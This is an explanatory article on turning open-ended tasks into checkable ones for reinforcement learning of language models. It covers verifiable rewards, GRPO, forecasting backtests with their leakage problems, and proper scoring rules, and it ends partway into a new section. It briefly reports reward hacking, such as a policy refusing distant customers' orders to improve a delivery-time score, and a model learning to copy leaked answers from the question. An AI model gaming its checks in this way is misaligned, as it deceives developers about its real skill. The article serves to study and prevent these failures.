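# Turning open-ended tasks into checkable ones: forecasting, simulation, decomposition and synthetic tasks

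## What makes a task checkable, and four ways to create a check

In reinforcement learning, a computer program attempts a task, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it after training the model to imitate text. At first, most of the scores came from people, or from a second model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. An ordinary program can score some tasks more cheaply, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that comes with tests. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on openly published training methods from the Allen Institute for AI, gave this approach its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

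Most valuable work, such as a business plan or a piece of policy advice, has no answer key that a program can mark it against. Researchers have tried four ways to give such tasks a manufactured check, meaning a check that someone creates for a task that had none. They score forecasts against later events, run the task in a simulation whose state a program can read, split the task into parts and check each part, or build the task backwards from an answer they already have.

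### How a model learns from a check

The policy is the model being trained, so called because it acts as a rule for choosing the next word or action. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task by the policy. The verifier is the program (sometimes another model) that decides whether a rollout passes, usually by comparing it with the ground truth, which is the correct answer or the real outcome.

A verifier can be very simple. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero on mathematics, code and logic, with hand-written rules as the verifier. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a program could find it and compare it with the correct answer. For code, the verifier ran the model's program against prepared tests. The model also received an equally weighted reward for using the required format, but nobody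 graded its reasoning. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The training signal comes from differences between attempts at the same question. DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a procedure that the company had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy produces a group of G rollouts for one question, and the verifier gives each rollout a reward r. GRPO then computes an advantage for each rollout, which measures how much better or worse it did than its group:

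$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model attempts a problem four times, and the verifier gives 1 to the first attempt, or rollout, and 0 to the other three. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The update raises the probability of every word in the first rollout and lowers the probability of the words in the others, in proportion to those advantages. To keep the change small, training caps how much any one update can gain by shifting a probability, and adds a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself. Every word in a rollout gets the same advantage, so the update also reinforces any muddled steps in a rollout that ended correctly.

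If all four rollouts fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) proved that most existing methods learn nothing from questions that the model always fails or always solves. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for the research institute Epoch AI. They heard that a usable task needs perhaps one success in 64 or 128 rollouts, and that a developer might drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

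Dividing by the standard deviation also gives more weight to questions that nearly every attempt fails or nearly every attempt passes, as Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. With two successes in four, each success gets an advantage of 1, compared with 1.73 for the lone success above.

### What makes checking cheap

Some answers take far less work to check than to find. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), gives the sudoku puzzle as an example: slow to solve, trivial to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. A new diet goes the other way, since anyone can propose one in a sentence and a proper test of it would take years. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and he breaks verifiability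 into five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. The verifier can check many solutions at the same time.
4. The verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely, with little noise.
5. The check grades by degree, so that it can rank several solutions to one problem.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, adds a condition that Wei leaves implicit. In his short 2025 post *Verifiability*, he asks whether a model can practise the task, which requires the task to be resettable, meaning that each new attempt can start from the same point as the last.

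Wei's evidence for his law is that AI systems have solved most of the popular benchmarks, and that nearly all of those benchmarks meet the first four conditions. The evidence is weaker than it looks. Wei himself notes that a test which is hard to mark would struggle to become popular, so there are few hard-to-mark benchmarks to set beside the easy ones. A comparison across kinds of work would be better, and Scale AI's *New Frontier of AI*, a talk at a 2026 machine-learning conference, offers a rough one: rapid gains in mathematics and code, limited progress in research planning and strategic decisions. (Scale AI sells training data and evaluations, so it has an interest in the second kind of work looking like the next market.)

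The verifiable frontier is the boundary between tasks whose results a program can easily check and those it can't. The boundary is blurred because many requests contain several requirements, and an answer may meet some and miss others. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) describes such tasks as partially verifiable. The boundary also moves. A competition problem becomes trivial to mark once someone has written the answer key, and code becomes easy to mark once someone has written good tests. Wei calls this front-loading the research. All four methods do this kind of front-loading for tasks where nobody can simply write down the answer key.

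### One open-ended task and four checks

Suppose a retailer ships everything from a single warehouse, and customers in the far half of the country wait too long for their orders. The owner wants advice on whether to open a second warehouse. Two good advisers might deliver quite different reports and recommendations. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) describes this as normal for open-ended work, where several answers can be valid and each may satisfy only some aspects of the request.

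The task does badly on every condition in Wei's list except the last, which it meets because profit is a matter of degree. Experienced managers will disagree about the right advice. The results take a year or more to arrive, the retailer makes the decision only once, and fuel prices or a rival's bankruptcy can far outweigh the effect of the warehouse.

Forecasting replaces the advice with a question that events will settle. If the retailer opens the second site in March, how likely is it that average delivery time over the following year falls below two days? The model states a probability, and after the year has passed the verifier compares it with what happened. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a fairly small model this way on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. They avoided the wait by using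 questions that had already closed and showing the model only earlier news. With another 100,000 machine-written questions in the training data, the model's combined forecasts were more accurate than those of o1, a much larger OpenAI model of the time, but much less accurate than the market's prices. They also found that GRPO's division by the standard deviation pushed forecasts towards 0% and 100%. For the retailer, the forecast leaves out most of the decision, including whether faster delivery may cost more than it earns. And if the owner stays with one site, the condition in the question never comes true and nobody can score the forecast.

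A simulated retailer can try both options. The builder writes a verifier and an environment, which is the simulated software, data, people and rules in which the model acts. Customers place orders, carriers run late, rent falls due, and the model plays through a year in minutes while the verifier reads the delivery records and the accounts. The builder can then reset the year and run it again without the second site. Smaller jobs inside the simulation, such as entering the new warehouse in the stock system, need their own checks. *UI-Mate* (2026), a report on models that operate software through its screen, sets a minimum for these checks: the verifier must return 0 on the starting state and 1 on a reference state in which the job is complete. A verifier that looked only for a second warehouse in the records would meet this minimum even if it also accepted a warehouse with the wrong address,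 so *UI-Mate* separately tests whether each verifier captures the instruction. The simulation leaves out anything its builder did not think to include, perhaps a competitor that cuts its prices in response. A more serious limitation is that the second site's profit depends on the demand and rent the builder chose, so a model that learns which advice scores well is learning the builder's assumptions about retail, which may be wrong.

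The parts of the report can be checked without any outcome, simulated or real, usually with a rubric, which is a weighted list of criteria for one particular task. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question. Criteria marked essential had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, and common pitfalls to avoid 0.9. A short rubric for the warehouse report might have two essential items (it uses the retailer's own order volumes; its sums for rent and wages are right), an important one (it considers enlarging the present site) and a pitfall (it avoids counting the same saving twice). A report that meets everything except the point about enlarging the present site earns 2.9 of a possible 3.6, or 0.81. Ordinary RLVR is the special case of a rubric with a single item, "the answer is correct". On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations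 with marking criteria written by doctors, the best rubric-trained model scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on a single overall mark. In that best version, a judging model was given the whole list and returned a single score, rather than separate verdicts to be added up, so part of the check was still a matter of judgement. A rubric also leaves the recommendation as a whole unchecked, so a report can meet every criterion and still give the retailer the wrong advice, and it earns no marks for raising a decisive consideration that nobody listed.

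The last method starts from a case whose answer the builder knows. For example, another retailer might have opened a second warehouse in 2018 and found that the savings on delivery never covered the rent. The builder collects the files that managers had before they decided, removes everything later, and asks the model whether the site will pay for itself. Unlike a bare forecasting question, the case includes the whole file, so the model has to find what matters in it. If no suitable case exists, the builder can plant an answer, for instance by generating a year of order data in which one carrier causes all the delays and asking why deliveries are late. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) applies the same idea to open-ended writing tasks by turning them into a game. The environment secretly makes one player the spy, so it can mark every accusation exactly; in the paper's phrase, "ground truth exists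 by construction". A past case shows only how one option turned out for one firm, partly through luck, and a model that read about the firm during earlier training can answer from memory. A planted answer avoids these problems, but a puzzle with exactly one cause is simpler than the owner's problem.

### Two questions for every manufactured check

In all four versions, a program marks a substitute for the owner's question, so the check may not measure what the owner wanted. If the verifier for the simulated retailer scores average delivery time, for example, a policy could score very well by refusing orders from distant customers. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the score without accomplishing the intended task. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently ranked resistance to it first among the qualities of a good task. Training makes a loose check worse because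 every update favours whatever scores well, including exploits that would never come up in an honest attempt. For this reason, DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for its reasoning tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that for tasks such as writing, where the company had no dependable rule, it relied on human-annotated examples and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps.

The skill a check trains must also carry over to the real task. A sound check can still train something narrow. For example, a model might learn to forecast delivery times well but give no better advice on warehouses. Early evidence from mathematics is discouraging. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared models on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to ordinary requests over those of a reference model, with a correction for length. Models trained against a verifier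 scored 29.9 after training on mathematics problems and 35.1 after training on questions from many fields, but a model trained on 46 times as many of the broader questions scored only 30.3. Training on chat requests with a reward model, which scores answers by learned preference, gave 61.2. DeepSeek's figures fit the pattern. DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored 77.9% on the competition problems but won only 24.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, while the final DeepSeek-R1, after further training stages with general material and preference rewards, won 87.6%.

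Some of that gap arises because a benchmark built on a judge's preferences will favour a model trained on preferences. Mathematics also differs more from chat than a delivery forecast does from advice about a warehouse. Training on one format can improve results on another. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubric training on free-form science answers also raised scores on a multiple-choice science test, by up to 7% in relative terms over training on a single overall mark. But none of these experiments trained a model on the checkable version of a task and then tested it on the open-ended original, which is the comparison the retailer would want.

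## Writing forecasting questions whose answers are already known

An owner who opens a second warehouse learns only a year later whether deliveries got faster, which is too long to wait for a score when training a model. Each GRPO update needs newly scored attempts at a batch of questions. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a forecasting model in about 1,300 updates. If events had taken a week to settle the answers to each batch, the run would have lasted about 25 years.

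Developers avoid waiting for outcomes by using past events that the model has not read about. A model's training cutoff is the date of the latest text it learned from. Its weights, the numbers that store what it learned, stay fixed after training, so the model still has to predict an event from the month after the cutoff. Asking a model to forecast past events is called backtesting. Its main weakness is leakage, in which information about the outcome reaches the model before it makes its forecast.

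Chandak and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen3, a family of open models whose weights date from April 2025. They kept questions from May to August 2025 for the final test, so those answers came too late to be in the models' training data. Their own training questions resolve between January 2024 and April 2025, and Qwen3 may already have been trained on some of the answers. Qwen3 has no official cutoff date. When prompted for one, the models most often output October 2023 or June 2024, and they usually treat events of 2024 as still to come. The researchers accept this uncertainty for the training questions. Any such question set also becomes outdated, because the next generation of models will have been trained on text about the same events.

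### Markets and newspapers as sources

Prediction markets, where people bet on or forecast events, provide questions that each come with a deadline, a rule for settling them and a recorded outcome. But people write the questions, so there are few of them, and most ask for a yes or a no. A model that reasons badly about a yes-or-no question still has an even chance of being right, and when it is right, GRPO reinforces the bad reasoning.

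The questions are also concentrated on a few subjects. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) found that Polymarket leans towards cryptocurrency prices and sport, while another site, Manifold, has many personal questions such as "Will I go to the gym today?" Of the 914 Polymarket questions in ForecastBench, a standard test of AI forecasters, 468 were about sport.

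News articles supply far more questions, and the answer can be a name that the model has to produce. But they bring a different bias, because newspapers seldom report what didn't happen. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a company that closes early in 2025. In 2024, a forecaster could sensibly have tried to predict its revenue for the third quarter of 2025. The answer is zero, but hardly anyone writes about the company after it closes, so no article prompts the question. Articles also lead to questions that nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. One question in a news-derived set is whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in that set have this fault, though they call the judgement subjective.

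### From article to question

To build their training set, OpenForesight, Chandak and colleagues began with 248,321 English-language articles from *Forbes*, CNN, the *Hindustan Times*, Deutsche Welle and the *Irish Times*. They used the model DeepSeek-v3 to write three candidate questions from each article. Each question had a short background, criteria for resolving it, and an answer, usually one to three words long, taken directly from the article.

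The same recipe turned a *Guardian* live blog into a question about who would become Ukraine's next prime minister, with a deadline of 17 July 2025. The only background given is that parliament is due to vote on the appointment. Under the resolution criteria, parliament's official announcement determines the correct answer, which must be the person's full name. The answer is Yulia Svyrydenko. A yes-or-no version would have had to name her, giving away most of what there was to predict.

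A second model, Llama-4-Maverick, then checked and edited the candidates. It rejected a candidate unless the article fully supported the question and answer, the question was about a future event, and the answer was definite by the publication date. If several candidates from one article passed, it kept the best. It also checked for wording that revealed the answer. Over 40% of the selected questions contained the answer outright, although the first model's instructions had forbidden this. Llama-4-Maverick replaced the revealing words with more general ones or rejected the question, which removed about 90% of these leaks, and a simple text search removed the rest.

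| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Written by the first model | 744,963 |
| Valid according to the second model | 295,274 |
| Best question from each article | 157,260 |
| After repairing or removing leaks | 150,500 |
| After filtering by type of answer | 62,279 |
| Resolving after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 |

The filter on answer types removes questions with numeric answers, so it would have discarded one asking how many days the retailer's deliveries will take. It discarded more than half of the questions that reached it. About 45% of the answers in the finished set are people's names, and another 20% are places.

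To test whether the editing mattered, the researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on three versions of the data, with identical settings. Training on 30,000 unedited questions made the model worse at forecasting. Training on 30,000 questions with the leaks removed made it better, and training on 10,000 questions that had passed every filter made it better still, in a third of the training steps. The researchers tentatively suggest that the model trained on unedited questions learned to copy answers from the question, which earns the reward in training but doesn't help when the question doesn't leak the answer.

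### How the outcome gets in

Even if a question's wording doesn't give away the answer, a model that can search may find it. Forecasting systems usually search the news, so in a backtest the builder has to exclude anything written after the forecast date. Ordinary search engines do this badly because publishers revise pages without changing the date on them. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January to September of that year. The engine returned a page dated 14 January that highlighted the prize. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with the search service Brave. When a model was forecasting a skiing event at the Winter Olympics from a simulated date of 30 January 2026, Brave returned a fan-written page dated 9 January that already listed the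 medallists from February.

The order of search results can leak information even when every page is old. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, the results were full of US politics, and one prominent article explained the Electoral College. Nobody had much reason to connect that date with the Electoral College until rioters stormed the US Capitol in January 2021, so newer knowledge had influenced how the engine ranked old pages. A filter can't easily catch this, so the remedy is a simple keyword search or a ranking model older than the questions. The ranking model in *FutureSim* finished training in mid-2025, before its questions begin in 2026. OpenForesight uses the same model for questions that go back to 2024, so later knowledge may affect which articles its forecaster receives.

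Leakage can also come from the choice of questions. In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A builder who collects resolved questions in 2025 will include this one, because she died in 2022. But she would not have turned 100 until 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if the answer was "no". Given the collection date, a model can answer correctly without any information about her health. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of a question set published by Danny Halawi and colleagues in 2024 had resolved early in this way and needed no forecasting. In a later set called PROPHET, at least 10% of the questions were trivial given that they had resolved by August 2024.

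Finally, the model may have learned the outcome in its original training. Companies publish cutoffs to tell users when answers become unreliable, but a cutoff doesn't guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and responded that it had no information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly dated a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi to 15 November. This suggests that its training data included later events but doesn't prove it, because newspapers in October had already discussed a possible visit and the model could have guessed.

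Training on forecasting questions can also teach a model about later events that give away the answers to earlier questions. For example, a model that has just learned who won an election can probably guess who won the primaries before it. Putting the questions in date order prevents this, but Paleka and colleagues point out that the model then practises only short-range forecasts, because it has always just learned the latest events. Chandak and colleagues tried training with and without date order and saw no notable difference.

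### Measuring the damage

A leaked fact matters only if it changes the forecast. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, measure this from the reasons that a model gives. Their system splits the reasons into single claims and finds the earliest date on which each claim could have been public. It then asks for the forecast again with different subsets of the claims, to estimate how far each claim moves it. That weight, φ, is a Shapley value, the average change from adding the claim over every possible order. The leakage rate is the leaked claims' share of the total weight:

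$$\text{leakage rate} = \frac{\sum_{\text{leaked}} |\phi_i|}{\sum_{\text{all}} |\phi_i|}$$

If three claims have weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 and only the last is leaked, the rate is 20%.

When the researchers told Qwen3.5-35B to ignore later events, its leakage rate on questions from before its cutoff was 5.2%. With date-filtered web search, the rate rose to 13.1%. On questions that resolved after the cutoff of every model tested, where memory could not help, the rates were 0.6% or less without search and between 16.7% and 18.5% with it, so nearly all of that leakage came through the date filter. Checking every claim and discarding the leaked ones cut the rate on the older questions by 83% to 89%, depending on the model. Search had raised Qwen3.5-35B's accuracy by 4.9 points, and 3.4 of those points remained after the checking, so most of the gain was legitimate. However, the measure can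 miss some leakage, because a remembered outcome can shift the probability without appearing among the stated reasons.

An easier and more common test compares a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff, and treats a drop as a sign of memorized answers. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that such a drop is almost no evidence of memorization. They scored five leading models only on questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, and compared the older half with the newer half. Four of the five did significantly better on the older half, which an auditor would read as leakage, although none could have memorized an answer. They did better because a model knows more about the world near its cutoff than about the world a year later.

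They also worked out why a faint memory does so much harm. Suppose the model's honest forecast is P, the outcome Y is 1 or 0, and memory pulls the forecast a fraction w of the way towards the outcome. The remaining error is (1 − w)(P − Y). The Brier score is the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, so it falls to (1 − w)² of its honest value, and the model gains a fraction

$$1-(1-w)^2 = w(2-w)$$

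of what complete memory would give it. Take an event that happened and an honest forecast of 40%, which has a Brier score of 0.36. A memory that pulls the forecast halfway, to 70%, lowers the score to 0.09. Half a memory has earned three quarters of the benefit.

Zhang and Stadie tested the effect by deliberately leaking answers. They gave two copies of one model the same further training, except that only one copy's news-style documents stated the outcomes. One document stating the outcome per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063. To measure leakage in a finished model, they either look for a sudden change at the cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, or compare the model with one that could not have seen the answers. With a matched comparison model, they found no significant leakage in any of five models, though they could have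 missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.10. They did find one clear sign of leakage in GPT-5.5, whose advantage over real-time forecasts by related OpenAI models fell by 0.078 at its documented cutoff in December 2025. However, that estimate had only 60 questions on one side of the cutoff, and a comparison with other companies' models did not show a significant drop.

### Replaying the news

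Avoiding search engines altogether is the surest way to stop them from leaking later information to the model. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, keeps snapshots of news pages as they were when it collected them. A builder can store these snapshots offline and show the model only those that existed on a given day.

*FutureSim* replays the first three months of 2026 in this way. The model begins on 24 December 2025 with about 7.1 million articles and 330 open questions, which Goel and colleagues produced from more than 10,000 Al Jazeera articles. It can search, read, submit up to five possible outcomes for a question with a probability for each, or move to the next day. Each new day adds that day's articles and reveals the answers to any questions that have resolved, so the model can learn from its mistakes during the run. It works in a sealed environment without access to the web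 or later files. The approach works because a forecast doesn't affect the events being forecast. A builder could replay the news around the retailer, but couldn't use it to replay the year that would have followed a different decision about the warehouse.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the replay in *Forecast-Dojo* for training as well as testing. It combines 18.8 million articles with Polymarket events. They began with 27,591 events and kept 1,568, dropping most of the others because they weren't traded steadily enough. *Forecast-Dojo* fixes the forecast dates in advance, so every model faces the same question with the same news available, whereas in *FutureSim* the model decides when to revise a forecast. The number of dates for each event is the square root of its number of eligible days, rounded and kept between three and ten. Any date can be reset and run again, which provides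 the repeated attempts that GRPO requires.

The last forecast comes at least two days before the event closes, because reports on the final day may already give the result. OpenForesight left a much wider margin, using no article from the last month before a question resolved. In 58.6% of cases, *Forecast-Dojo* relies on a page's own stated publication date, and an editor may have changed the page between that date and the snapshot. As a safeguard, a model read the 15 most relevant articles for each event and rejected the event if they revealed the outcome. A forecasting model that makes hundreds of searches could still find a revealing article outside those 15.

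### Checks to run before trusting a question set

1. Give a capable model each question together with its source article. Chandak and colleagues did this with a larger Qwen3 model, which answered 95% correctly. A much lower figure would suggest that many of the recorded answers are wrong or ambiguous.
2. Try to answer the questions with a weak classifier that can't really forecast. On one set of yes-or-no questions made from news, Paleka and colleagues found that such classifiers scored over 80%, which means that the questions contained shortcuts.
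3. Find the earliest date on which the answer was public. Goel and colleagues discarded a question about a health meeting in April 2026 because a model with web search judged that the answer had been clear since the previous November. Chandak and colleagues ran a similar check on their test questions but skipped it for the training set because of the cost.
4. Remove any question for which only one answer could have been settled by the day of collection, as with the Queen's hundredth birthday.
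5. Count the model's future from its release date, which is a firm limit, and not from its stated cutoff. Then run some questions from after the release with search switched on. Any leaked facts in the model's reasons must have come through the search.
6. Separate training and test questions by time, and drop events that straddle the boundary, as *Forecast-Dojo* does. Using different newspapers for the two sets, as OpenForesight does, also shows whether the model has merely learned one outlet's habits.
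7. Read the surviving test questions by hand. Chandak and colleagues started with 1,000 and, after their automatic checks and a manual review, kept 302.

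## Training a model on how events turned out

Training a model on closed questions requires a rule that turns a forecast and its outcome into a reward, and the rule has to allow for luck. A forecaster can be right to give the retailer a 70% chance of faster deliveries, and deliveries may still stay slow. In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) count this randomness in outcomes among the main obstacles to training forecasters.

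### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Suppose the true chance that average delivery time falls below two days is 70%. A forecaster who says 70% has a Brier score of 0.09 if the event happens (0.3 squared) and 0.49 if it doesn't (0.7 squared), and lower is better. The average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Every other answer does worse on average:

| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score |
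|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

If the true probability is q and the forecaster states p, the average score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term comes from the uncertainty of the event, and the forecaster can't change it. The term before it is zero only when p equals q, so honest forecasts get the best average score. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. For training, developers reverse the sign or subtract the score from 1, so that better forecasts earn higher rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.25, so any useful forecaster should score below that.

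A reward for accuracy alone doesn't have this property. If the model earns 1 for favouring the side that turns out right and 0 otherwise, it earns 0.7 on average in this example whether it says 51% or 100%. Training therefore gives the model no incentive to keep its confidence in line with the evidence.

The log score, the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also proper. It punishes confident mistakes far more heavily than the Brier score does, and without limit if the model gives 0% to something that happens. Developers therefore set a floor under the probability, which means the score is no longer quite proper. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *ALPHABET*, a report on a forecasting agent of that name, that with a floor of 0.001, a forecaster facing a one-in-2,000 chance scores better on average by reporting zero than by reporting the true chance. The Brier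 score needs no floor. It also made training steadier than the log score did for Mantic, which builds AI forecasting systems. Mantic reported this in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 post it wrote for Thinking Machines, whose training service it used.

The advantage of honesty appears only over many events. If each event has a 70% chance of happening, a rival who says 80% scores better than an honest forecaster whenever the event happens, which is seven times in ten. The honest forecaster still leads on average, but by only 0.01 per event. That lead would take about 340 independent events to reach twice its standard error, the usual threshold for telling a real difference from chance.

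Forecasting suits GRPO better than mathematics does in one respect, which is that nearly every question contributes to the update. Forecasts for the same event seldom match exactly, so their Brier rewards differ. In mathematics, many groups of rollouts get identical rewards and contribute nothing. Mantic could therefore use groups of only eight rollouts.

### Scoring an answer that the model has to name

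A question such as "Who will be Ukraine's next prime minister?" has no fixed list of options to assign probabilities to. Chandak and colleagues had their model, OpenForecaster, give its best answer and the probability q that this answer is right. A second language model then judged whether the answer matched the true one, so that "Geoffrey Hinton" and "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" counted as the same person. They used different judges for training and testing, which agreed about 97% of the time, and a manual check found them accurate in at least 95% of cases.

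The score adapts the Brier rule, and here higher is better:

$$S = \begin{cases} 1-(1-q)^2 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

If an answer has probability c of being right and the model states confidence q, its average score is 2cq − q². This is highest, at c², when q equals c. Since c² grows with c, the model does best by choosing the most likely answer and stating its true confidence in it.

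On hard questions, this score rewards a well-calibrated guess barely more than an answer of "Unknown". A guess with a 10% chance of being right, given with 10% confidence, scores 0.19 when it is right and −0.01 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.01. "Unknown" with zero confidence always scores 0, which is slightly better than the guess does nine times in ten. A model that overstates its chances does worse, because the same guess at 25% confidence averages −0.0125. After training on this score alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples.

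Chandak and colleagues fixed this by adding 1 to the reward for a correct answer. The average reward is now 0.11 for the honest guess and 0.0875 for the overconfident one, so guessing is better than answering "Unknown". The extra point doesn't depend on q, so the best confidence to state is still the true one. With the combined reward, the model answered "Unknown" in only about 4% of samples. On the validation questions, it was more accurate than the model trained on the score alone and matched it on the score. The model trained on accuracy alone had an average score below zero, which is worse than answering "Unknown" every time.

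Training only on free-form questions did not improve the model's forecasts on yes-or-no questions, so the final training set added 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site that doesn't use real money. On the 302 held-out questions, the resulting 8-billion-parameter model had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model roughly 15 times its size. It named the right answer more often than the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, but slightly less often than the other large models in the comparison. On FutureX, a public forecasting test, it was the most accurate by a wide margin and had close to the best Brier score, though the sample was small, at 86 questions.

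The recipe also worked on a non-Qwen model, Llama 3.1 8B, which had no earlier reinforcement learning and gained 25 percentage points in accuracy. OpenForecaster's long-range forecasts also became more consistent, which the researchers could check without waiting for outcomes. On questions reaching to 2028, a measure of how much someone could profit by betting on the model's contradictions improved by 44%.

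### How GRPO makes an honest forecaster overconfident

Under a proper scoring rule, honest forecasts score best on average, but the training update has to preserve that average. GRPO usually divides by the group's standard deviation, which does not preserve it. For example, if an event has a true chance of 90% and a group contains two rollouts with forecasts of 85% and 95%, both are equally far from the true chance, so training should favour neither.

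If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.0225 and 0.0025, and the bolder rollout beats the group's mean by 0.01. If it doesn't happen, the scores are 0.7225 and 0.9025, and the bolder rollout falls 0.09 behind the mean. On average the gain and loss cancel out, because 0.9 × 0.01 equals 0.1 × 0.09. But in a group of two, each reward is one standard deviation from the mean, so dividing by the standard deviation turns every advantage into +1 or −1. The bolder rollout now gets +1 nine times in ten and −1 the other time, for an average of +0.8. The rare loss no longer counts for more than each common gain, so nothing stops training from making the forecast more extreme.

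Ye and colleagues prove a general version of this as their Proposition 2. Let qₖ be the true probability of outcome k given the evidence, and let σₖ be the standard deviation of the reward across the policy's possible forecasts when k is what happens. With a small constant ε that prevents division by zero, and in the limit of large groups, the update pushes the policy towards a different target:

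$$\tilde q_k = \frac{q_k/(\sigma_k+\epsilon)}{\sum_j q_j/(\sigma_j+\epsilon)}$$

Dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation, σ, gives less weight to outcomes under which the rewards vary widely. Training still favors honest forecasts only if σ is the same for every outcome. Subtracting the group's mean without dividing by σ doesn't change the direction of the average update.

For a yes-or-no question with a Brier reward, the size of the shift follows from the proposition, although the paper doesn't work out this case. Suppose the forecasts cluster around the honest value q with a small spread s that is still much larger than ε. If the event happens, the reward is −(1 − p)², which near q changes at a rate of 2(1 − q), so its standard deviation is about 2(1 − q)s. If the event doesn't happen, the reward is −p² and its standard deviation is about 2qs. Putting both into the formula gives

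$$\tilde q = \frac{q/(1-q)}{q/(1-q)+(1-q)/q} = \frac{q^2}{q^2+(1-q)^2}$$

An honest 70% becomes a target of about 84%, and an honest 90% becomes about 99%, which raises the odds from 9:1 to 81:1. If the forecasts then gather around the new target, the same calculation gives 729:1, so the process doesn't stop short of certainty. Only a forecast of exactly 50% stays the same. The log score leads to the same formula. The proposition covers only a single update in which every rollout has the same evidence, so it doesn't show where a whole training run will end.

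Experiments show forecasts moving towards certainty, as the formula suggests. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) made up 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with a known rate of "yes", and trained a minimal model to output a probability between 1% and 99%. With the division, the model output 1% for every category with a rate below half and 99% for every category above it. The expected calibration error was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it. This measure groups forecasts by stated probability and averages the gap between those probabilities and how often the events happened.

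The same pattern appeared with real laboratory data. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, predicted whether turning down a gene would strongly affect a given set of other genes in a cell. Its calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy was almost the same in both cases (67% and 68%), so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

Ye and colleagues repeated the test on world events with GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters. Many of their questions have more than two options, so they add up the squared gaps for every option. These scores run from 0 to 2 and aren't comparable with the yes-or-no scores above. The model finished at 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it when trained on a Brier reward, and at 0.779 and 0.687 when trained on a log reward. The untrained model scored 0.731 in the paper's main comparison,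 so training with the division made the model worse. Malformed answers explain some of the gap in the Brier runs, where there were 121 out of 3,188 with the division and 3 without it, but not the gap in the log runs, where there were 10 and 13.

### Training on evidence collected in advance

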